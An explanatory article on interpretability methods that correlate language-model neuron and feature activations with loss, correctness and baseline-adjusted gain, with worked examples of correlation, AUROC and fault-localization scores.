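# Correlating Neuron Activations with Model Performance and Prediction Error

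## What is measured, and what it can show

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and output. One of its simpler procedures is to run a model on many questions, record how active each internal part is and how well the model answers, and check whether any part's activity rises or falls with the quality of the answers. "Activation-performance correlation" is a description of this check, not the name of an established method. Similar work appears under other headings, including probing, error detection and the study of hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers.

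A neuron that becomes active before a model makes an error could serve as a warning, and it might even help an engineer find a fault to repair. These two uses need different evidence.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token gets a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last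 position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which are the model's prediction of the next token.

Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector, so the vector after layer 10 is the starting vector plus everything the ten layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split the computation into separate contributions.

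### What counts as a unit

A unit is one number in a network's internal state, and its activation is that number's value for a given input or token. Published studies use several kinds of unit, and results for one kind may not apply to another.

The MLP neuron is the most familiar unit. An MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream at one position, the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A neuron is one entry of the intermediate vector σ(W₁h + b₁). *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron whose weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.666. The example uses ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has large negative weights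 and a weighted sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero. In many newer models, the MLP has an extra gating step and a neuron's activation can also be negative, which affects how the sign of a correlation should be interpreted.

A residual-stream coordinate is one entry of the running sum. It is easy to record but harder to interpret than an MLP neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that σ acts on MLP neurons one at a time, which encourages the network to align meaningful content with single neurons. Nothing comparable happens to the MLP's output after W₂ mixes the neurons. When they searched for small sets of units that reproduce a behaviour, the sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP-output coordinates.

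Sparse-autoencoder features come from a second, smaller network that researchers train to expand a vector from the model into a much longer list, with nearly every entry zero, and then rebuild the vector from that list. Each entry is a feature, with its own direction in the model's vector space. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used for comparison made the list eight times as long as the vector. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, so the features leave out some of what the model computes.

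### Superposition

A single neuron often stands for more than one thing, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap.

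Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two independent properties, each present with probability p, share a single number h. The first property adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. If later computation treats a positive h as indicating the first property and a negative h as indicating the second, it is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand when p is one in a hundred. A linear readout does far worse, recovering only half the variance of either property, however rare the two are.

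Suppose the model errs more often when the first property is present, and the second has no bearing on error. The correlation between h and error is then 1/√2, about 0.71, of the correlation between the first property and error. If both properties correlate equally strongly with error, their effects cancel and h has zero correlation with error, even though every input with a nonzero h has a higher risk of error.

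A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that two properties can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to both properties, but the directions do not overlap and the network loses no information.

With a better method of ranking units, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost fully on a test of subject-verb agreement. Neurons did as well on this test as features from sparse autoencoders, which became popular as a way round polysemantic neurons. The result makes neurons a reasonable choice again, after many researchers had concluded that they were a poor place to look. The test is narrow (the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents"), so it does not show which sort of unit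 is best for finding errors.

### One row per item

Loss is the model's error on one item. For a language model, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.82 gives a loss of 0.2, and a probability of 0.045 gives 3.1. Correctness is a coarser measure, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Now take a simple case. A researcher asks a model where various people were born, and notices a unit that fires on rare surnames. The record might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each birthplace is a single token):

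| Surname in the question | Unit A (rare surnames) | Unit B | Loss on the birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Jones | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Brown | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Pettigrew | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Ormerod | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Twelvetrees | 3 | 0 | 3.1 |

A real table can have thousands of rows and, for a large model, hundreds of thousands of unit columns. A unit has a value at each token in a question, so researchers have to choose which one to record, for example the value at the last token of the name. This choice isn't visible in the table.

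Correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers move together. The standard version, Pearson's coefficient, is calculated from each value's deviation from its column's average. The two deviations in each row are multiplied, and the products are added up. This total is then divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. For unit A it is 6.9/√(8 × 6.74), or 0.94. For unit B it is −0.25, which is not evidence of a relationship when there are only six rows.

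### Two senses of "prediction error"

In the table, an error is a fault in the model's output, which a person identifies by comparing the output with the correct answer. Neuroscience and reinforcement learning also use "prediction error" for an internal signal of the difference between what a system expected and what happened. A unit that became active whenever an unlikely word appeared in a text would carry such a signal.

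The two senses of error differ in timing. A transformer produces its probabilities for a token before that token enters the computation. A unit that predicts a wrong output must therefore be active at an earlier position, while a unit that registers surprise can respond only once the surprising token is present. Either kind of error can also occur without the other. When a model states a false birthplace with high confidence, the false word was the likely one, so there is nothing unexpected for an internal signal to register. A misprint in a newspaper article produces a high loss and perhaps a surprise signal, but few people would say the model had made a mistake. Temporal-difference error, the change in expected success from one step of a response to the next, is an error in the internal sense.

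### Association, prediction and causal effect

A coefficient of 0.94 means that unit A's activity is associated with error in these six rows. To find out whether the activity can also predict error on new questions, the researcher needs to test it on them. Recording the activity alone does not establish whether it has a causal effect, that is, whether changing it would change the error.

The surname unit shows why. People with rare surnames are, let us suppose, people about whom little has been written, so the model had little to learn from. The unit may cause errors, say by disturbing the recall of facts that the model does hold. It may reduce them, by holding back a common but wrong guess, and still go with error because it is active only where the questions are hard. Or it may have no influence on the answer and merely mark the hard inputs. In that last case rarity is a confounder, a third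 property that drives both the activation and the error. All of these stories can produce the same table. They part company when somebody switches the unit off, because the loss on rare surnames then falls, rises or stays where it was. (A loss that stays put is weaker evidence than it looks, since other parts of a network can make up for a missing one.)

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions into the three levels of Judea Pearl's ladder. From lowest to highest, these are association, intervention and counterfactuals, which are claims about what the model would have done on one particular input had the activation been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the level above. Even accurate prediction shows only association, because a confounder can make a forecast reliable. Shi and colleagues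 use a finer scale of six levels. The lowest requires showing that some decoder beats a guess made without the activations, and the highest requires an account that correctly forecasts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

The common methods differ in whether they measure association, prediction or causal effect. Correlation measures how strongly a unit's activation is associated with performance. Probing trains a small model, often a logistic regression, to predict correctness or error from activations, and its accuracy on held-out items shows how well it can do so. Attribution approximates a unit's causal effect by estimating, usually from gradients, how much its activation raised or lowered the loss on a given input. Ablation tests that effect directly by replacing the activation with zero, its mean or another value and running the model again.

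In everyday life, one thing often predicts another without causing it. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of boxers, who seldom wear glasses. Boxing predicts good eyesight, but taking boxing classes will not improve anyone's vision.

A pattern inside a network can also predict a behaviour while working against it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one that only counts opening and closing parentheses and one that requires proper nesting. Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, and these models usually applied the nesting rule to new strings on which the rules disagree. Yet ablating the heads showed that some of them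 had been suppressing the nesting rule. The parallel with the surname unit is loose, because this study compares heads across models rather than units across inputs.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares a correlational score with a causal score for individual neurons, its term for coordinates of attention-head outputs. The correlational score is how much knowing which of eight bins a neuron's activation falls into reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt belongs to the "network" or the "ordinary" class. The causal score is the fall in the log probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to zero. The two scores can disagree because the correlational score does not use the model's output.

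Sometimes an intervention confirms the obvious interpretation of a unit. Feucht and Bau describe an older experiment on an image classifier in which removing a single unit that responded to snow cut accuracy on "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. Even this result does not establish localization, the claim that this unit carries the function and no other could serve equally well. Joshi and colleagues make this point about ablation in general, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) makes it about prediction, where a small set of neurons can predict very well without being the only set that would.

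### A real counterpart to the surname unit

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something close to the surname unit in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between. They then scored each sparse-autoencoder feature by the share of unknown names on which it was active, minus the share of known names on which it was active. Some features fired almost exclusively on unknown names, across all four categories. Because "unknown" names are those the model answered wrongly about, the score measures an association between activation and error.

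They then intervened on the chat version of the smallest model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the strongest "unknown" feature pushed refusals to almost 100%, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Raising the strongest "known" feature lowered refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a player who does not exist.

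So a feature that correlates with error can suppress false answers, at least in a model whose training encourages refusal. The same feature can also interfere with recall, so it can fit two of the explanations about rare surnames at once. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" direction weakens the attention heads that carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms.

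A related arrangement exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's internal computations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, they found that the model refuses by default and that "known entity" features suppress this refusal.

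## Choosing the performance measure and the baseline

The last column of the birthplace table held the loss, but another measure of performance could have produced a different list of interesting units. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave this choice open in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*. Their method correlates the activation of every MLP neuron with a "helper metric", which can be any number that depends on the input and the model's output, such as the loss, a label for the kind of question, or the model's confidence.

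One of their experiments is close to the simplest form of activation-performance correlation. They gave multiple-choice arithmetic questions to a small version of Qwen 1.5, an open model from Alibaba, and used the loss on each question as the metric. After each question they placed 20 trained vectors that adapt the model to the task, and recorded neuron activations at those positions. For the neuron they selected, the ten questions with the lowest activations were all multiplications in which the last digit is enough to identify the answer. (56510 × 52373 has to end in 0, so a choice that ends in 5 or 9 can't be right.) The correlation thus revealed a shortcut that nobody had labelled in advance. They left open whether the neuron plays any part in the model's use of that shortcut. Questions with a shortcut may also just be easier, and a low raw loss doesn't show whether the question was easy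 or the model was skilful.

### Four measures of performance

Per-token loss is the easiest measure to collect. The correct answer is whatever token comes next in the text, so a researcher can gather millions of rows without a grader. However, a high loss often reflects text that could continue in many ways, rather than a mistake by the model. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A model that knew everything about the lake would still have a high loss on the shorter prompt. A unit that activates where many continuations are possible will therefore correlate with loss, even though its activation doesn't indicate that the model lacks knowledge.

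Loss needs no grader, but it depends on the reference text. The loss goes up if the reference answer is wrong, or if it is correct but worded differently from the model's answer. Refusals distort the loss less visibly. A chat model that would have begun its reply with "I'm sorry" assigns little probability to the first token of the reference answer, so the loss is high whether or not the model could have recalled the fact. Chat training also raises the loss on ordinary text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on a mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Perplexity per word was 9.9 for Llama 2 7B and 13.9 for its chat version.

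Correctness is closer to what users care about, but a person or an automatic method has to grade the answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows how grading mistakes affect AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Mistakes unrelated to the score only add noise, which in the worst case lowers a good score's AUROC towards 0.5, the value for guessing. If the mistakes and the score have a common cause, the result is biased, and more data will not remove the bias.

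Santilli and colleagues studied measures of uncertainty, but their argument applies equally to a neuron's activation. They found that answer length affected both the uncertainty scores and the grading. Graders that count overlapping words tend to mark long answers down, even correct ones. Under such graders, the length of an answer detected errors about as well as proper uncertainty methods did, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading. A unit that is active before long answers could therefore appear to detect errors because the grader marks those answers down. Language-model judges also agreed best with people on 450 answers that the researchers had graded by hand. This makes them the sensible default, although a judge built on the model under study may share its errors.

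A researcher who scores each answer as correct or incorrect must decide how to treat refusals. If the researcher counts them as wrong, the "unknown name" features that Ferrando and colleagues found will correlate with error partly because they prevent an answer. If the researcher drops them, only the questions the model answered remain, and the analysis may miss a unit that works by triggering refusals. It is safer to record refusals separately and run the analysis both with refusals counted as wrong and with them dropped.

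Success rate over repeated samples is a finer version of correctness. Language models usually draw their answers at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same question can come out right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in scores accordingly:

total variance = variance of the success rate between questions + average variance between answers to the same question

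Averaging K answers divides the last term by K. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the success rate is 0.16 with ten answers and 0.05 with a hundred. Averaging helps a search over units because a unit's activation at the end of the question is the same on every run, so it can correlate only with the part of the score that differs between questions. (The same quantity, estimated partway through a response, is that response's expected success.) Averaging doesn't correct for a grader that rejects the same correct phrasing every time, and it doesn't determine how to count refusals. A model that refuses four times in ten and is right the other six has a success rate of 0.6 if refusals count and 1.0 if they don't.

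The model's confidence, such as the probability it gave to its answer, can be measured without an answer key, so grading errors don't affect it. But confidence doesn't measure performance, since a false birthplace stated confidently would count as a good result. It can stand in for correctness only as far as the two agree, and they can disagree badly on refusals, because a stock apology can have a very high probability. Long answers also look less certain than short ones, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each less than one.

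If the budget allows it, success rate with a checked grader is probably the best of these measures for questions with short factual answers. Loss is the practical choice for running text because there is nothing to grade. Loss is also the measure that most needs a baseline.

### What a baseline is for

A loss of 4.0 may be poor on one token and excellent on another, so researchers run a simpler predictor, called a baseline, on the same items to see how hard they are. Gain over baseline is the baseline's loss minus the model's loss on the same item, so a positive gain means the model did better. In this literature, "baseline" can also mean a unit's usual activation, such as the mean used in an ablation, or a simple method that a new method has to beat.

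The simplest baseline is the average loss over all items. Because it is constant, a unit's correlation with the gain is just its correlation with the loss, with the sign reversed. A baseline must vary from item to item to account for difficulty.

A token-frequency model gives each token a probability equal to that token's share of a large corpus, whatever the context. An n-gram model also uses the n − 1 preceding words. To estimate the probability of "in" after "the largest lake", it divides the number of times "the largest lake in" occurs in the corpus by the number of times "the largest lake" occurs. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) computed such probabilities for n from 1 to 5. They took the counts from each language model's training text. Where a sequence never occurred, they used a shorter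 one.

They then compared these numbers with the predictions of 1,418 models and training checkpoints. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities that the models gave to words. The log probability of the actual word is the loss with its sign reversed, so a unit can correlate strongly with raw loss merely by following how common words are. (Units connected with word frequency do exist, among them the "token frequency neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).)

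The best n for an n-gram baseline depends on how far training has gone. Michaelov and colleagues found that a model's predictions first resemble word frequencies, then two-word statistics, then the statistics of longer sequences, while the resemblance to the shorter ones weakens. A gain over a two-word baseline therefore means something different early in training than at the end.

A smaller language model is a stricter baseline because it uses the whole context and predicts much of the same text poorly. The larger model's improvement over this baseline is roughly the effect of its extra size. If the two models split text into different tokens, their per-token losses aren't comparable. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore multiply the probabilities of the tokens within each word and compare the models word by word.

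An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and gain over it reflects what the later training changed. This gain can be uneven across tokens. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked its loss on some 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell markedly on 26% of them, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. Many of the losses also went up and down between checkpoints. With this kind of baseline, most tokens have little gain to explain, and the gain on an individual token can depend on which checkpoint the researcher saved.

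### How the baseline can change the sign

In an invented example, half the tokens are easy and half are hard. The model's loss is 1.0 on each easy token and 4.0 on each hard one. An n-gram baseline has losses of 1.2 and 6.0, and a smaller language model has losses of 1.2 and 4.1. One unit in the model fires only on the hard tokens.

| Measure | Easy tokens (unit silent) | Hard tokens (unit active) | How the unit looks |
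|---|---|---|---|
| Model's loss | 1.0 | 4.0 | harmful |
| Gain over the average loss, 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | harmful |
| Gain over the n-gram model | 0.2 | 2.0 | useful |
| Gain over the smaller model | 0.2 | 0.1 | harmful |

Every row uses the same unit, text and model. Measured by raw loss, the unit looks harmful because it is active where the model predicts badly. With the n-gram model as the baseline, it looks helpful because it is active where the model improves most on simple word statistics. The smaller model improves on the n-gram model nearly as much on the hard tokens, so the unit looks harmful again when the smaller model is the baseline.

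The scale also matters. Losses are logarithms, so a gain of 2.0 means that the model gave the correct token 7.4 times the probability that the n-gram model did. But both probabilities are small, 0.018 and 0.0025, and differ by only about 0.016. On the easy tokens the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.30, a difference of 0.07. The model's advantage in probability is therefore larger on the easy tokens, and the sign changes again. Tjuatja and Neubig accept a group of words if the median difference between two models exceeds 0.1 in probability or 1 in log probability, to avoid missing either kind of advantage.

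### Subtracting the baseline or regressing on it

Subtraction assumes that each extra point of loss for the baseline ought to mean one extra point for the model. Regression estimates the relation from the data instead. In the example with the n-gram baseline, the line through the two kinds of token is

model's loss = 0.25 + 0.625 × baseline's loss

which gives 1.0 for the easy tokens and 4.0 for the hard ones. Nothing remains for the unit to explain, so after regression it looks neither harmful nor useful. The slope also explains why the unit looked useful after subtraction. Every additional point of baseline loss adds 0.375 to the gain, so any unit that marks hard text will correlate positively with it.

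Regression can do no more with this example, because the unit fires on all the hard tokens and no others. In real data, the unit would be inactive on some hard tokens. Suppose that, among tokens with a baseline loss of 6.0, the model's loss averages 3.6 when the unit is active and 4.4 when it is inactive. The unit's activity is then associated with better performance on equally hard text, as far as the baseline can measure difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty has the same problems as adjusting for any other confounder.

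Michaelov and colleagues had a similar reason to look beyond simple correlations. One of their measures of similarity in meaning had a correlation of almost 0.7 with log word frequency, so frequency might have explained its relation to the models' predictions. They therefore tested what each predictor adds to an analysis that includes the others. A unit's activation can be tested in the same way, by adding it to a regression that includes the baseline's loss.

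Both approaches suffer when the baseline is noisy, but subtraction suffers more directly, because the baseline's loss goes into the gain whole, accidents included. The variance of a difference is

Var(baseline − model) = Var(baseline) + Var(model) − 2 Cov(baseline, model)

The last term cancels the shared difficulty of the items but not noise found only in the baseline. If that noise has as much variance as the true gain, a unit that correlates at 0.5 with the true gain correlates at only 0.35 with the measured gain.

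A trained model's loss on a fixed text is the same every time, so the noise in this case has other sources. For an n-gram model it comes from sequences that occur only once or twice in the corpus, and for a small model or a checkpoint it comes from accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. When performance is correctness, the random sampling of answers adds much more noise, and Wang's measurements can be used to calculate how much. For the difference between two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the sampling of answers. Variance is the square of the standard error, so stable differences between questions make up less than a fifth of the variance when each model answers once. Even a unit that tracked these stable differences perfectly could not correlate above about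 0.45 with the difference between the two models' scores.

The limit is even lower when the baseline is closely related to the model. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and found that the ratio was about one to six. By the same arithmetic, no unit could reach a correlation above 0.16 with a difference based on one answer per task. Averaging 36 answers per task would raise the limit to 0.71. A baseline similar to the model shares more of its difficulties, which is the reason for choosing it, but it also leaves less real difference to find.

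Regression avoids adding the baseline's noise at full strength, but noise in a predictor flattens the estimated slope. Some of the text's difficulty then stays in the residual, so a unit that responds to hard text can still correlate with the residual. Averaging several baselines, such as small models trained from different random starts, reduces the noise and helps with both subtraction and regression. Subtraction is suited to finding where a large model outperforms a small one, for example to decide which requests are worth the extra cost. Regression is better for testing whether a unit carries information about performance beyond the difficulty of the text.

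### Published comparisons with a reference model

Lin and colleagues based a training method on "excess loss", which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a reference model on the same token. This is gain over baseline with the sign reversed. They trained the reference model on a small set of good mathematical text, then trained TinyLlama on a larger collection, using only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss to compute the training loss. They reasoned that the model can still learn a token that the reference model predicts much better, whereas a token that both predict poorly may be noise. Average accuracy on a group of mathematics tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same collection. Token-level differences in loss between models evidently contain useful information, but the method does not examine any units.

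Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether the activations of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 Meta model, reveal where the predictions of the larger LLaMA 65B would be confident. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one token. The two models' entropies are correlated, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only the small model's uncertainty. To prevent this, they trained separate probes on tokens for which the small model's entropy lay in a narrow band, such as between 2 and 3. This is one way to hold difficulty constant without assuming a linear relationship.

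Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model's activations to distinguish tokens on which a large model was nearly certain from those on which it was about as uncertain as the small one. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9, although leaving out the cases in between made the task easier. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles also worked on code, with an AUROC above 0.8. The activations therefore contain information about where a better model would do better, beyond the small model's overall uncertainty. However, some tokens are mislabeled because the large model also lacks knowledge, and a probe that combines thousands of units does not show which of them matter.

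No published study seems to correlate a model's own units individually with gain over a baseline, although such work could exist under another name. The closest is *BehaviorBox*, which compares two language models. For each word in a large body of text, Tjuatja and Neubig took a 768-dimensional vector from a separate language model, Longformer, and appended the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined vectors, with extra weight on the two probabilities, and kept the features whose words showed a clear difference between the models.

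*BehaviorBox* found that the 13B versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 did better than the 7B versions on archaic spelling and dialect, while Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 2 13B on runs of tabs in stories. Such differences can distort a search over units. If the 7B model is the baseline, a unit in the 13B model that responds to those tabs would look harmful. However, the features in *BehaviorBox* describe kinds of text and come from a separate autoencoder whose inputs included the models' performance, so they are not units of either model.

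In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) use attribution to compare units across checkpoints. A neuron may change its role during training, so they trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They then divided the size of this effect by its total across all checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, an open research model, a feature for plural nouns that denote people had 2% of its total effect after 1 billion training tokens, 68% after 4 billion and 30% after 286 billion. These shares measure a feature's effect at one checkpoint relative to the others, so a feature with a tiny effect throughout training can still have a large share at one checkpoint.

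## Scoring units one at a time

Once each item has a performance measure, a researcher reduces each unit's activations to one number per item, computes a statistic relating those numbers to performance, and ranks the units by the result. The choice of reduction or statistic can change which units rank highest.

### From many tokens to one number

A unit has a value at every token of a question, but the answer has only one mark. Suppose a unit has the value 8 at one word in the middle of a ten-token question and 0 at the other nine tokens. Its mean is 0.8, its maximum is 8 and its value at the last token is 0. In a hundred-token question that contains the same word once, the mean falls to 0.08 but the maximum is still 8.

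Averaging a unit's activation over a long text can hide brief responses. The maximum keeps them, but it tends to rise with length. A unit that fires at random on one token in a hundred will fire at least once in about 10% of ten-token questions and 63% of hundred-token questions. If the model gets long questions wrong more often, this unit's maximum will correlate with error even though its firing is random.

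Some recent studies use only the activations at the last token of the prompt, where attention can have gathered information from the whole question. These activations are available before the model answers, so they could serve as a warning of an error. "Last token" needs a precise definition because a chat model's prompt ends with a few formatting tokens after the user's question. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) uses the last of these, not the last word of the question.

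Another choice is to average over only the tokens that state the answer, such as "Leeds" in "She was born in Leeds, in the north of England". The model makes its factual claim at these tokens, but somebody has to find them first, which in free-form replies can take another call to a language model, as Derogar Odolou and colleagues point out. Activations at these tokens may also reflect the word the model has just written.

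The trained vectors that Zhao and colleagues placed after each question avoid the problem, because every question then has the same extra positions. The idea comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), who put such vectors before the text in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, they compared using these vectors with taking the mean or maximum activation over the ordinary input tokens. They found many neurons that predicted the task's labels well when they used the trained vectors, but hardly any when they used the mean or maximum. They did not establish why. One drawback is that the scores describe the model with the vectors attached, which may behave differently from the model alone.

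Neurons can rank very differently at different token positions. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, ranked the MLP neurons of four models by how well each neuron separated wrong from right answers to medical questions. The rankings at different positions had a Spearman correlation (defined below) of only 0.03 to 0.10. The overlap they report implies that two lists of the top 50 neurons shared about three neurons in one model and, on average, fewer than one in another. These overlaps are small, but larger than random lists would have. The exact positions compared are unclear because the paper describes its main one both as the last prompt token and as the first generated token.

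### Four statistics

Pearson's coefficient works with a continuous measure such as loss, or with correctness coded as 0 and 1. A single extreme value can change it a lot. In the birthplace table, the surname unit had a coefficient of 0.94. If its activation for Twelvetrees had been 30 instead of 3, the coefficient would have been 0.76, even though the order of the surnames would have stayed the same.

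Spearman's coefficient applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the values, with tied values sharing their average rank. Because it depends only on order, it is 0.82 for the surname unit whether the last activation is 3 or 30. This makes it a safer choice for neurons that occasionally take very large values.

AUROC also depends only on order, but it needs a division into right and wrong answers. It is the chance that the unit's activation is higher on a random wrong answer than on a random right one, with a tie counting as half. There is no need to compare every pair. A researcher can rank all the answers by activation, lowest first, add up the ranks of the wrong answers to get R, and compute

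AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀)

where n₁ is the number of wrong answers and n₀ the number of right ones. The subtracted term is the smallest value R could have. Vankadaru and colleagues use this formula and then keep the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A neuron that goes quiet before errors can then rank as high as one that becomes active.

Accuracy when active, the easiest score to explain, is the share of correct answers among items on which the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. It is most informative when compared with the accuracy on the remaining items. Zero is a natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, but a model with a gating step has no such obvious choice, and changing the threshold can change the ranking of units.

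High activation alone is weak evidence that a unit matters to a particular question, because the unit may be just as active on every other question. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, tested this in Llama 2 7B. They boosted or suppressed a few neurons for each question, then divided the average change in the probability of the right answer by the change on unrelated questions. Neurons chosen by high activation gave ratios between 1.0 and 1.1, so changing them affected unrelated questions about as much. Random neurons gave ratios from 0.55 to 2.0, and those chosen by the researchers' proposed gradient-based method gave 4.4 to 41.2.

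### A unit that fires on one answer in ten

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A unit is active on 100 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, its activation is either 1 or 0.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Unit inactive | 240 | 660 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The model's accuracy is 40% when the unit is active and 660/900, or 73%, when it is not. For two columns of zeros and ones, Pearson's formula reduces to

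r = (60 × 660 − 40 × 240) / √(100 × 900 × 300 × 700) = 0.22

and Spearman's gives the same value. For the AUROC, there are 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The unit is active only on the wrong answer in 39,600 pairs and only on the right answer in 9,600. The other 160,800 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (39,600 + 80,400)/210,000, or 0.57.

The model is wrong on most of the answers for which the unit fires, but the unit's AUROC is only 0.57, close to chance, because it rarely fires. It is inactive on 240 of the 300 wrong answers and cannot separate those from the right ones, so 77% of the pairs are ties. Even if the model were wrong on all 100 answers for which the unit fires, the correlation would be only 0.51 and the AUROC 0.67. Both statistics depend on how many of the model's errors the unit covers, while accuracy when active depends only on the answers for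 which it fires.

Software engineers use the same four counts to find bugs. They run a program on many tests and count how often each statement runs in tests that fail and in tests that pass. A statement that runs mostly in failing tests is "suspicious", and there are several formulas for how suspicious. With units in place of statements and wrong answers in place of failed tests, two of these formulas give

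Tarantula = (60/300) / (60/300 + 40/700) = 0.78

Ochiai = 60 / √(300 × 100) = 0.35

Tarantula compares the share of wrong answers on which the unit is active, 20%, with the share of right answers on which it is active, 5.7%. The score is 0.5 when the two shares are equal. Of all the answers on which the unit is active, 60% are wrong. Ochiai is the geometric mean of this 60% and the 20% used by Tarantula.

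The scores can disagree completely, as they do for these four invented units and the same 1,000 answers:

| Unit is active on | Accuracy when active | Accuracy when inactive | Correlation | AUROC | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers, all wrong | 0% | 71% | 0.15 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 100 answers, 60 wrong | 40% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 500 answers, 200 wrong | 60% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
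| All 1,000 answers, 300 wrong | 70% | none | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Tarantula and Ochiai rank the units in opposite orders. The unit that is always active has the highest Ochiai score, even though it gives no information about error. A unit that fired only once, on a wrong answer, would have a perfect Tarantula score. The units active on 100 and on 500 answers have the same correlation, although accuracy drops much more when the 100-answer unit is active, and the 500-answer unit covers over three times as many errors.

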